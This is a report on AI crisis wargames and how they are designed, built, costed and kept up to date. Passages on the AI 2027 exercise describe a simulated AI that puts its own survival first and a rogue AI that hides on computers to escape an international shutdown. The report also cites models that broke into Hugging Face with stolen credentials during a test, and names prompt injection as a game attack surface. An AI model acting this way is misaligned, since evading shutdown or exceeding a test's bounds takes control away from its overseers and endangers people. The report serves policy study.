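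Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players agreed to slow down or develop the final technology jointly in only a few games. In those games the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Negotiations that started in the last turn mostly failed. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check compliance.

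Theft was one of the most common events in the games. Teams stole model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, or the secrets of how to build one. Players who had led for most of the game could discover in the last few minutes that a rival had their technology. Surprisingly often, one alliance led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could upset the balance at once. The facilitators thought that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up military power, possibly because teams could do it in secret.

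Sudden crises also changed the course of games. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its advanced chip factories, which set Western companies back considerably. Disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it, and they also made the players less trusting. Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of harms that nobody had dealt with and hostile actions between the United States and China.

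It is tempting to read these patterns as predictions, but the designers wrote some of them into the rules.

| Pattern that facilitators reported | Design choice that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments fall behind the companies | New AI products create concerns unless governments act early |
| US policy is less consistent than China's | Dice decide a US presidential election every two turns |
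| China nationalises companies more easily | The US team may have to pass extra checks |
| AI advances very quickly | The designers chose a pace faster than their own median forecasts |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about having deliberately chosen the pace of AI and the burden on governments. These assumptions may be reasonable, but a game cannot confirm an assumption built into its rules. A minister who hears that governments fell behind "in most games" should know that falling behind is the game's default outcome.

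Other patterns came more from the players' choices. No rule prevented the leading team from delaying deployment. No one told the Chinese government and Chinese company teams to cooperate, yet their players spent most turns at the same table, planning together. These patterns are better evidence of how people behave in the game, but still weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. Most players came from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which weakens the facilitators' finding that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements.

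The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in AI risk. The clients for the others included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups. The study has no client category for governments, although it lists three games under "other". It is therefore useful for seeing how informed people play, but it contains little direct evidence about ministers or legislators.

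Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the same three people helped design the game, ran it, interpreted the results and helped write the paper. These three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they exchanged lessons throughout, so their recollections are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also note that the game concentrates on large companies and brings in start-ups only as outside shocks, although they think start-ups have produced many of the most innovative AI systems.

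Running the games also changed the facilitators' minds, which is a less obvious difficulty. They became more worried that an AI race could cause a war, and more accepting of a Chinese victory in such a race as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western states. The facilitators had used their own judgement to decide many of the outcomes that persuaded them, so the games may partly have reinforced what they already believed.

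### What the extra work buys

The four main arguments for fully building a game are that it keeps the rules consistent, lets runs be compared, makes trade-offs visible and depends less on one gifted facilitator. Intelligence Rising supports some of these arguments better than others.

CSER credits written rules with making games more consistent and allowing a wider range of people to take part fully. The core rules stayed much the same throughout the 43 games and gave players a common starting point and set of choices. But facilitators still differed in how they handled important questions, including whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system was. Their judgement about the AI system's safety can decide how the game ends.

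Stable rules also make it easier to compare runs. The facilitators would have had more trouble identifying twelve groups of recurring patterns if each game had used different actors and technologies. But the games were far from a controlled experiment, because the number of players ranged from 4 to 60, some groups played online and others in person, and players knew more about AI in the later games. To find out whether inspections make a treaty last longer, for example, researchers would need to run similar groups with and without inspections, keeping everything else the same. The facilitators instead ran games for whoever asked, and clients paid for 22 of the 43.

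Keeping games comparable can also get in the way of improving them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used the 2023 policy tree because the tree had changed the design significantly. This was the right decision for the study, but its findings come from a version that the designers had already begun to replace.

The US military uses repeated games differently. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) reports that defence officials said games should run in series and alongside other methods, and that no single game should justify a major decision. The Navy's logistics game of May 2022 was the second of three, and its designers used results from the first and from two related games by the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research centre. In a series like this, each game helps to shape the next, so the rules do not need to stay the same.

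The strongest case for a built game is that players see the consequences of their choices build up over several turns. A company has to decide how much research capacity to put into safety when the same capacity could help it overtake a rival. If it neglects safety, it may have to make up the missing research just before the final roll. A government that ignores the side effects of AI products in the second turn has to govern in a less stable world in the fourth. RAND's players can argue about such trade-offs, but they can also recommend an expensive measure without having to give up anything later. However, the designers of a built game decide how much speed a company loses by working on safety, and a different rule could make caution look foolish or make it seem to require no sacrifice.

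The evidence is weakest on whether rules reduce the need for a gifted facilitator. CSER says they do, but only Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, and all three had helped create the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that resolving actions on the spot can be difficult, since players may raise anything from machine learning to nuclear strategy. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the game's charity, had at least eight facilitators by April 2024, four of them still in training, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). It had also standardised the game's materials to help recruit facilitators and make workshops more consistent. Other people can therefore learn to run the game, but it is not yet clear whether their games would turn out like the designers' own.

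### How long it takes to build

Build time is the time from the decision to make a simulation to its first real run. The workshop that produced the first structured version of Intelligence Rising lasted five days. But the designers had been running free-form exercises since July 2017, and the first game in the 43-game study took place in September 2020, just over three years later. The three-year figure better reflects the effort, because the workshop relied on what the designers had learned from the earlier exercises.

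A fully built game need not be large. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise, using the term for games with far more rules than RAND's. They contrast it with full-scale wargames, which run for several days and sometimes more than a week. These need many adjudicators, facilitators and notetakers, and take from several months to a year or more to plan. The larger Pentagon games GAO describes are on this scale, with hundreds of participants. Intelligence Rising takes players four hours, which is still twice what RAND asks of an official.

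### What it costs

Technology Strategy Roleplay's accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to keep a small game going. The charity spent £192,548 in the 18 months to April 2024, but about £150,000 of this was a grant to a company making a documentary film. It recorded 19 games in that period, with an estimated 152 players, so the remaining £42,500 or so comes to a little over £2,200 a game, or £280 a player. The charity earned only £8,745 from its activities, about a fifth of its spending outside the film, and relied on donations for the rest.

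These figures understate the game's cost. They leave out most of the design work, which was done before the charity existed, and the value of volunteers' time. Two of the three trustees had full-time jobs at CSER, and facilitators often waived their fees. The charity lists the loss of volunteers and trained facilitators among its main risks. Its spending rose to £220,110 in the year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Technology Strategy Roleplay*, but that total is not broken down by activity, so it cannot be used to update the cost per game.

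Professional military games cost far more. GAO asked 42 US defence organisations what they had spent on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and their answers totalled at least $279 million, or about $56 million a year. That total covers only analytic games, not educational ones.

GAO warns that the total is neither complete nor reliable. Seven of the 42 organisations gave no costs, and the Pentagon does not require any of them to budget for wargames or track what they spend. Some request money for games in their annual budgets, while others use whatever funds are available. A Joint Staff division that runs games with its own employees does not record the hours they spend on them. US European Command does not know what share of their time its contractors spend on wargaming, and the Defense Logistics Agency said that working out what it pays outside providers would require "extensive forensic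 research". The true figure is therefore probably higher, by an unknown amount.

The Pentagon's Wargaming Incentive Fund offers a better guide to the price of a single project. It has $10 million a year for games on subjects that matter to senior leaders, and it approves about half of requests. Most awards are between $200,000 and $500,000. Around 60 per cent of the money goes to federally funded research centres that design and run games, and the rest covers other expenses such as travel. Even a $200,000 award is several times what the charity spent in 18 months on everything except its film. The comparison is loose because the military projects may involve classified information and must produce an analysis for a sponsor.

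Secrecy also makes games more expensive and harder to run. Most Marine Corps wargames are classified, and the service has had trouble finding secure rooms for the most sensitive ones. It planned a dedicated centre at Quantico, Virginia, projected to cost $79 million, which it expected would let it run twice as many games. Outside providers may also lack access to the information a game needs, which officials said can make the results less realistic.

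Organisations that can afford a professional game may still have to wait for one. The Naval War College told GAO it had the resources to meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its games. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for US military operations, said they lacked the staff or other resources they needed. Officials at the commands complained that without their own wargaming staff they could not run games quickly when events in their region changed. Specialists at the research centres are in high demand and can take a long time to deliver their reports after a game.

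Gruetzemacher and colleagues think policymakers might get more from narrower games about particular risks, or from a longer game that still falls short of a full-scale wargame, than from another game as broad as theirs. Their charity has since helped present a narrower one, *Science 2030*, which covers five years of AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* lists Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as the other presenters. To develop such games quickly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest starting with decision games, in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a short scenario and explaining their choices.

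## What can a lightweight prototype do, and where does it fall short?

Intelligence Rising took three years to make, and few organisers can spend that long on a game. A lightweight prototype is a simulation built in days or weeks from a short scenario, some roles and very few rules, and it is easy to change afterwards.

One player of Intelligence Rising condensed it into a page of instructions, *AGI development role-playing game*. The game is for 8 to 20 people, divided into the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet, Tencent and the "AI Alignment Community". The instructions give the number of groups as four but list these five, an error that testing would probably have caught. Up to three "game makers" write secret goals, resources and weaknesses for each group. The game takes about three hours and has five rounds, each representing three years. The game makers open a round with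 five to eight scenarios. The groups then negotiate for 20 minutes, during which each may hand in one private action. They also have 10 minutes to present up to two public actions each.

The instructions don't include a method for deciding whether an action works. The game makers just write the next round's scenarios, with an extra five to ten minutes to do so. If every group uses its full allowance, they have 15 actions to resolve, or about 40 seconds for each. A matrix game has a procedure for resolving actions, and the players share the work.

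### How a matrix game works

In a matrix game, players argue for what they want to happen. Brynen gives the basic formula as "I will use X to do Y, with desired effect Z". In a common version from *Free Engle Matrix Games*, a set of free rules, the player states an action and its result, then gives three reasons it should happen.

Other players can argue that the action would fail, or that something else would happen instead. Somebody then sets the odds based on those arguments, and the player rolls dice. In University XP's explanation of matrix games for classroom use, an umpire lets an action succeed without a roll if nobody opposes it. If the only objection is weak, the action keeps a high chance of success. The group can therefore spend most of its time on the actions it disagrees about.

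The shortest version in *Free Engle Matrix Games* has no turns. Anyone can add to the story, and anyone who dislikes an addition can demand a roll of two dice. If the total is 7 or more, the event happens and nobody can alter it; otherwise, it cannot happen at any point in the game. Play ends when the players have solved the problem they started with.

Versions also differ on who sets the odds. Brynen describes the whole group working them out in discussion, while in the other two sources a referee or umpire sets them. There is a good case for using the group with policymakers, because a Treasury official and a former ambassador will probably know more between them than any one umpire. But junior players may not want to tell a deputy secretary that a plan is bad. An umpire can do that more easily and will also be quicker.

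### A worked turn

The following example turn is invented, and its rule for changing the odds is only one simple possibility. Its scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI. In the story, Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights of a leading American company's model.

The player leading the Chinese government announces the action. The country's hackers, with the help of an employee they have recruited inside the company, will copy the weights so that a Chinese laboratory can run the model within a month. The player gives three reasons:

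- The company's security can keep out criminals, but not a determined state.
- The employee already has access to the right servers.
- The company is too busy racing its competitors to watch its staff closely.

By default, the umpire requires the player to roll 7 or more on two dice. Each reason the group accepts lowers that number by one, and each objection it accepts raises it by one. The group accepts the first two reasons and rejects the third as guesswork.

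The other players object. The chief executive's player points out that the weights fill several terabytes, so sending them out of the building would set off alarms. The US President's player reminds the group that counterintelligence officers began vetting the company's staff in the previous turn. A third player doubts that the Chinese laboratory could get the model running in a month even if it had the file. The group accepts all three objections.

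The Chinese player changes the plan. The hackers will copy the file in small pieces over three months, and the laboratory will run the model whenever it can. This answers the objections about the alarms and the deadline. But the President's player replies that a slower theft gives the vetters more time to find the employee, and the group accepts that too.

| Stage of the argument | Needed on two dice | Chance of success |
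|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 or more | 58% |
| Group accepts two reasons | 5 or more | 83% |
| Group accepts three objections | 8 or more | 42% |
| Revised plan answers two of the objections | 6 or more | 72% |
| Group accepts a new objection to the revised plan | 7 or more | 58% |

The player rolls a 4 and a 2, and the theft fails by one. The group still has to decide what failure means. It might agree that the company noticed the copying halfway through and tightened its security, making later attempts harder. The Chinese planners in *AI 2027* worry about this. They think they may get only one chance, so they have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. In the illustration, the failed theft also gives the other players something to decide, since the company now has to tell the government and the President must decide whether to accuse China publicly.

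The odds finished where they began, but the argument was useful because it changed the plan and raised several questions that the organisers could look into afterwards, such as whether AI companies would notice a large file leaving in small pieces. The 58 per cent reflects what one group found convincing that afternoon, not how likely such a theft is in reality. It's possible that nobody in the group knew how the company guards its weights.

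An objection lowers the chance of success by about 17 percentage points when it raises the target from 7 to 8, but by only 11 when it raises the target from 5 to 6. Under this simple rule, a minor objection also counts for as much as a decisive one, so a fluent player can gain an advantage by raising many minor objections. An umpire who weighs the arguments can correct for that, but the outcome then depends more on the umpire's judgement.

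Open argument is especially awkward for espionage, because the people playing the victim have heard the whole plan and may find it hard to act as if they hadn't. The organiser can have the spying player submit the action privately, as in Intelligence Rising, but then the facilitator has to think of the objections alone.

### Speed and unexpected moves

According to Brynen, designers can often produce a matrix game in a few days or less, and a group can play it in half a day. A designer can sometimes change a manual game in minutes with a pen, or with a word processor and a printer. He says digital wargames can cost millions of dollars and take months or years to build. Software is hard to modify, so the sponsor and the developers have to spend a long time agreeing on what it should do before anyone writes it. In the 1990s, the US military tried to build a system that would let its simulations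 communicate, and the development cost grew from $69 million to almost $1 billion.

Brynen takes part of his explanation from the wargaming historian Matthew Caffrey. During the Cold War, new Soviet weapons took years to develop and Soviet doctrine changed slowly, so a wargame that took years to build was still useful when it was ready. Technology and adversaries now change faster. Brynen also cites a 2019 RAND survey of 32 US and allied wargaming centres, which found some moving away from the Pentagon's official, mostly digital tools because these were inflexible. Manual games remained in use whatever other technology the centres were trying.

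Brynen is an advocate as well as a scholar, and has given a presentation on advanced matrix gaming to the British defence ministry's research laboratory. He doesn't say how long particular games took to make. "A few days" is plausible for the writing, but it can hardly include the time an organiser needs to learn the subject or find an afternoon when a dozen officials are free.

His other argument is about creativity, and his main example is the game in which children with blankets and spray paint beat armed robotic vehicles. The Red player, who represented the enemy, simply told the umpire what the children would do. Brynen thinks this freedom is especially valuable for new technology because a weaker opponent will look for cheap ways around it that its builders may not have thought of. In an AI crisis, a minister might similarly ask the electricity company to cut off a data centre, or offer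 the laboratory's engineers immunity if they walk out. A matrix game can deal with either proposal in a few minutes.

The example also shows how much a quick ruling can leave out. Whether the children succeed depends on whether the soldiers controlling the vehicles would fire on them, which an umpire cannot determine from a table of sensor ranges. Brynen's source is his own unpublished review, and he does not describe how the umpire reasoned. In a game for officials, the organisers should record the umpire's reasoning, because a general who loses robots this way will want to dispute the ruling.

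### Short games for busy officers

US Air Force headquarters has used short games with more structure. Bolger-Cortez and Brill (2021), who both worked on these games there, describe them in *Agile wargames*. They start by arguing that getting a general for a whole day is extremely hard, and that getting one for a week takes an order from a higher-ranking general or a mandate from Congress.

An "agile" game covers one narrow part of a war and reduces the rest to a few simple rules. Players often make only three or four decisions per turn, such as where to put resources or who should carry out an action. The designers borrow rules from commercial board games, which already represent activities as different as assembling a hamburger and arming a fighter jet. The designers ran more than 15 games in 2020, which lasted under three hours on average.

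These games have written rules, so players have less freedom than in a matrix game. The designer has to decide in advance which three or four decisions matter, and a player who thinks of an unplanned move, such as using spray paint, may not be able to make it. But players learn the game quickly, and different groups face the same choices.

Bolger-Cortez and Brill propose running the same game three or four times with one difference between the runs. For instance, the organisers might give the players slightly more resources in the second game to see how their priorities change. In an AI version, the government could have independent inspectors in one run and have to rely on the company's word in another.

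Bolger-Cortez and Brill also suggest that the runs could support "difference-in-difference" analysis, which seems optimistic. That method compares a group before and after a change with another group that did not experience it. Three or four small games will rarely provide suitable groups. Officers who play each time will have learned from the earlier runs, and new officers may have different opinions. The more realistic benefit, which they also mention, is a better conversation about why the priorities changed.

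Bolger-Cortez and Brill suggest that a 70 per cent solution in three hours may be more useful than a 95 per cent solution after a week of play. The percentages are figurative, since nobody can measure how complete a wargame's answer is. Bolger-Cortez and Brill limit the claim to ideas at an early stage and don't expect conclusive answers. They want the results to feed into more detailed games, models or written concepts.

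Within those limits, the argument for a short game is strong, particularly for ministers and legislators. A minister will not come for a week, so the alternative to a three-hour game is usually no game. The argument is weaker if officials treat the rough answer as final. For example, a group might decide in three hours to shut down a set of data centres without finding out that hospitals depend on them.

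### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The best-known free-form game about AI comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The game takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to the project's *About Us* page. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running a copy. Both sides are using the AI to speed up their own research.

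The organisers chose this starting point because they consider it the last moment in their scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction. They think major governments are unlikely to step in before then, but will consider extreme measures afterwards. It is sensible to use the written scenario up to roughly the point where the forecasters lose confidence, and a game for what follows.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes a session he took part in. A dozen people sat around a conference table. Some played roles such as the US President and a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the project guided the discussion. In other sessions,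 players have represented China or the head of a leading AI company.

Adler played the AI. The written forecast fixed its capabilities, and a dice roll set its initial values. The roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Adler then decided what it would do.

A person playing the AI can react to what the government does, bargain with it and exploit quarrels between the other players, which is a clear advantage over putting the AI in a briefing, as RAND does in Robot Insurgency. The dice also help, because nobody can assume at the start that the AI is trustworthy or hostile. This reflects the organisers' belief, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

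But a person cannot think like a superintelligence, as Adler admits, and his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. If the facilitator allows only moves the human player can explain, the game will make a very capable AI look easier to beat than it would be. The facilitator could instead let the AI succeed on the grounds that it must have thought of something, but then the humans lose only because the facilitator assumed they would.

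The second problem seems to have affected a Washington exercise that used the *AI 2027* scenario, which a participant describes in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. When the AI openly went rogue, they took a few months to shut it down internationally and unplug all the servers, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In the closing discussion, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps in a way that none of them could imagine.

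The participant's main lesson is that one rogue copy might be enough to win. But the players had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to fight it, so the outcome might depend on what opposes the rogue system. The speed of the shutdown is useful for a government to study, since officials can find out how long an international shutdown would take. The final defeat is much weaker evidence, because the players judged that the AI would find a plan to beat them but did not see it carry one out.

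### What players and organisers report

The organisers had run the exercise more than 30 times when they wrote *About Us*. Players included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The AI Futures Project lists tabletop exercises among its managing director's duties, and it drew on such exercises again for *AI 2040*, a scenario about how countries could delay superintelligence.

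Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. In some runs, the governments do too little and the leading company ends up with the power. In others, they intervene, and the AI may or may not turn out to follow human intentions.

Some of this comes from the design. A game in which AI improves at the pace of *AI 2027* will tend to reach superintelligence unless the players stop it, and one that opens with a successful theft has cyberattacks from the start. The scenario and the game are also not independent. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, which now provides the starting point and pace for further exercises. If new players reach an ending like the written one, that adds little support for the forecast.

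The organisers report that the exercise has helped their own thinking and that of many participants. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for a software developer, also mentions positive reviews. Both claims come from the organisers, who published no survey results with them. Adler gives stronger testimony, writing in his title that the session changed how he thinks about AI risk. But he was already among the people the makers of *AI 2027* thank for feedback, so he was hardly a sceptical outsider. A congressional staff member with no background in AI might react differently.

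### The facilitator as bottleneck

A lightweight game relies on the facilitator to supply much of its content. In the AI Futures exercise, the facilitator has to follow a dozen people for four hours and judge moves involving diplomacy, computer security and AI research. The team wanted an online version, with language models playing the other characters, partly so that nobody would have to facilitate it. They hoped millions of people might eventually play.

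Other organisers can't easily copy the game. One reader who offered to help build the online version found very little about the game's mechanics on the *AI 2027* site and asked whether a description existed anywhere. The project will run the exercise for people who apply, or help them run it themselves, but outsiders still can't read the rules and work out which results depend on them.

The matrix game's procedure offers some protection here, because a facilitator who has to hear reasons and objections before setting the odds will find it harder to impose a private theory of AI. The players can at least see which arguments changed the odds. In the one-page game they can't, because its makers leave for ten minutes and return with the new state of the world.

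### Weak comparison and thin detail

"Every TTX is different," the AI Futures Project writes of its tabletop exercise. That variety is part of the appeal for players, but it makes it much harder to learn from a set of runs, because the groups, their choices and the AI's values, which are set by dice, all vary between games. The organisers' published summary uses words such as "sometimes" and "in a few cases" instead of numbers, though even with exact counts, readers could not tell why some games ended in war.

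Organisers could borrow from the agile method and give up only the dice roll that sets the AI's values. They could fix those values for a series of runs without telling the players, and change one other feature between runs, such as whether the United States and China have a private channel. This would make the debriefs easier to compare, though a handful of games still wouldn't prove anything about real governments.

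A lack of detail is harder to fix, because lightweight games run quickly by leaving out most of the world. Brynen accepts this limit in matrix games. The Washington exercise shows where missing detail can matter. *AI 2027* describes a model whose weights fill several terabytes, and an AI of that size would need a lot of hardware to run. A game that tracked computing power would have made the players argue over how much a hidden copy could do with "a few computers here and there", which might still be a great deal.

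More detail is not always better, however. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of slides by the officer in charge of the British military's wargaming school, quotes the engineer F. W. Lanchester in defence of simple models. Lanchester argued that a model can come so close to the real world that it reproduces the mysteries it was meant to explain. Readers of a two-hundred-page rulebook on AI, for example, could no longer tell which rule had produced the disaster. A designer can add detail only where the decision depends on it. For a shutdown, that probably means the computing power and the time needed to reach the machines, while the rest of the economy can stay vague.

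### Games that look cheap

Even a good prototype may fail to impress its intended players. Brynen warns that matrix games, however useful, can look too simple, too cheap and too "analogue" to some senior officials. Those who expect a game about digital technology to be digital may not take a map, some cards and two dice seriously.

Their suspicion has some basis. A minister can't easily judge a game's quality beforehand, and money spent on it is at least a rough sign that somebody checked it. A game written last week may not have been tested at all. But a game's appearance is a poor guide to how well it was tested, whether it looks polished or rough.

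Brynen's warning rests on practitioners' experience, and there is some evidence against it. Former cabinet-level officials have played RAND's short "Day After" games, even though they are mostly discussion. RAND's reputation probably reassures people who would hesitate to play the same game for an unknown organiser. An organiser without that reputation may do better to spend any spare money on a facilitator the officials already respect than on software.

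## How do build time and flexibility affect a simulation about future AI?

A simulation about future AI begins to go out of date while its designers are still writing it. RAND normally sets its games 12 to 18 months after the day of play, but it started running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 with an attack set in late 2025 or early 2026. Smith and colleagues were still checking references for the after-action report on 19 September 2025, so its first readers saw it at around the time the fictional attack was set. If an organiser reused the scenario unchanged at the end of 2026, the attack would be set about a year in the past.

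### How a scenario ages

A scenario is harder to update when real events overtake part of its story than when one of its dates has passed. Robot Insurgency treats an AI that attacks on its own as something no government has faced. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community, to complete the test. They had combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was nothing like the scenario's attack, which kills 26 people. But players who remember the real incident will ask how it ended and who was responsible, and a briefing written in 2025 won't contain the answers.

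Institutions and laws change too. Smith and colleagues list players from the Department of War, with a footnote explaining that the law calls it the Department of Defense. An organiser can easily update a name. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about attacks, is harder to keep up with because Congress has repeatedly extended it for short periods. If an extension lapsed between two runs, the second group would find it harder to get information from companies, and a decision that had been easy for the first group might become the second group's main argument.

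A simulation's start date can also arrive before the technology it depicts. The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, and its exercise begins in April 2027 of that scenario. Todd (2026), a writer on AI, estimates in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that real progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's first 24 months of progress would take 27 to 34 months, and the real world would reach the exercise's starting point between summer 2027 and early 2028. People playing in April 2027 would therefore face a simulated AI somewhat more capable than any that existed.

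### How fast AI moved in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI, publishes a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the AI system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent in the official setup (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

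Those scores come from the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the test preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, so a designer who wants to tell ministers what AI can do needs to know the setup as well as the model. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it solved a game, and was wrong within six months of launching the test. A team writing a wargame in its spare time is unlikely to predict AI progress more accurately.

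Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a problem of that difficulty in September 2026.

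Forecasters don't always miss by this much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7. The median forecasts for several other tests were also close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for crisis simulations because Robot Insurgency, the European exercises and the congressional wargame of July 2026 are all about cyberattacks.

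The economy has changed more slowly than AI models have. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. A designer in early 2025 who gave the AI of 2026 modest mathematical ability and put a third of office workers out of a job would have underestimated the AI's ability and overestimated its effect on employment.

Todd's rule of thumb is also that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months. A designer who trusts this rule still has a year of uncertainty, and RAND sets its games about a year ahead.

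### What lasts longer

In April 2023, members of the House select committee on China used maps and markers to play a wargame that opened on 22 April 2027, 72 hours into a Chinese attack on Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2023). In July 2026, members of the same committee played another game about a Taiwan crisis in 2027. The second game included cyberattacks on AI systems, which would have meant little to most legislators in 2023, but in both games members had to weigh how far to confront China over Taiwan.

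The problem of attribution has also persisted. Robot Insurgency withholds the attacker's identity. In the 2026 game, everyone knew that China was behind the military exercise around Taiwan, but not whether it meant to coerce the island, blockade it or invade. In both games, players have to act before they fully understand the threat, and a better language model would not change that.

Authority to act changes slowly because it depends on ownership and law. Private companies own most of the US ports, railways and airports that the military would need in a war, so officials have to persuade as well as command. Trust between rivals takes the longest to build. A new AI model release will not create the private channel to China that every Robot Insurgency group wanted before the crisis.

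These parts can still suddenly become outdated. Smith and colleagues suggest a later version of Robot Insurgency in which the government can quickly analyse and attribute the attack. If the real government gained this ability, the first turn would lose most of its conflict, because players would know immediately whether to confront China or ask it for help.

### The July 2026 congressional wargame

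CSIS ran its game for the House members on 21 July 2026, about three and a half months after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was notably good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CSIS's event notice, *Opening Remarks* (2026), gives the game's subject as China obtaining "Mythos-level" AI. Members of the homeland security committee had seen Anthropic demonstrate Mythos in May, so some of them could connect the fictional threat to that demonstration.

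Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five of the players. The Republicans were Michael Guest of Mississippi, Eli Crane of Arizona and Michael McCaul of Texas, who led the members' side of the exercise. The Democrats were Shri Thanedar of Michigan and Pablo José Hernández, Puerto Rico's non-voting delegate. Committee staff also played.

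The members played Washington, and the AI agent Red Kraken played Beijing. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten "attack surfaces". CSIS took five of these from the ordinary transport system: roads, airports, ports, freight railways and the tracking of ships. The other five were stolen credentials, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics software and "prompt injection" (tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions). A side won an attack surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. For example, if the members had put two tokens on the ports and Red Kraken five, Red Kraken would have won them.

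The game lasted three moves. The members first spread their tokens across old and new targets, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days. The members then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and added the logistics software and IT companies that connect shippers with the military. In the third move it targeted the data that AI-enabled logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. CSIS interprets this as a strategy of buying time, in which China did not need to destroy anything permanently if it could delay American forces while Washington decided what to do.

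The public could watch half an hour of opening remarks. Three days after the game the House Committee on Homeland Security issued a press release, and CSIS published a short commentary by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, who direct two of its programmes. The commentary describes the pattern of each move but doesn't give token counts or report what the members argued about, so outsiders can't tell how close the contest was or whether a different defence would have worked. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund more games with AI agents across government. This may be good advice, but CSIS builds such games and could benefit from the funding.

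The game is good evidence that an organiser can present a new technology to legislators within months. It is weaker evidence about build time, because CSIS does not say when work began. Some of the material was older, including CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy and the records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations on which it trained the agent. The game also seems to depend fairly little on Mythos. Stolen credentials, misinformation and prompt injection were familiar before April 2026, and the ten attack surfaces would still make sense if a different company had released a different model. That is probably why CSIS could make the game topical so quickly.

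The size of the AI gap between the US and China was already an unstable assumption that week. McCaul told the players that China was "three to five months behind us", but in the committee's press release three days later, he said that China was "no longer months behind us". This may only have been a change of emphasis. But the size of the gap affects how urgent everything else in the scenario is, and a designer who fixed it in the rules would soon have to rewrite them.

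### The arithmetic of build time

In a hypothetical example, suppose a scenario's assumptions about AI hold for 15 months after they are written, the midpoint of RAND's 12-to-18-month range. Build time uses up part of that period, so a team that needs 12 months to build the game can use it for 3 months, while a team that needs a week can use it for nearly all 15. If the assumptions hold for only six months, the slower team's game is out of date six months before anyone plays it. This would have happened to such a team if it had assumed in March 2026 that AI could not handle unfamiliar puzzle games.

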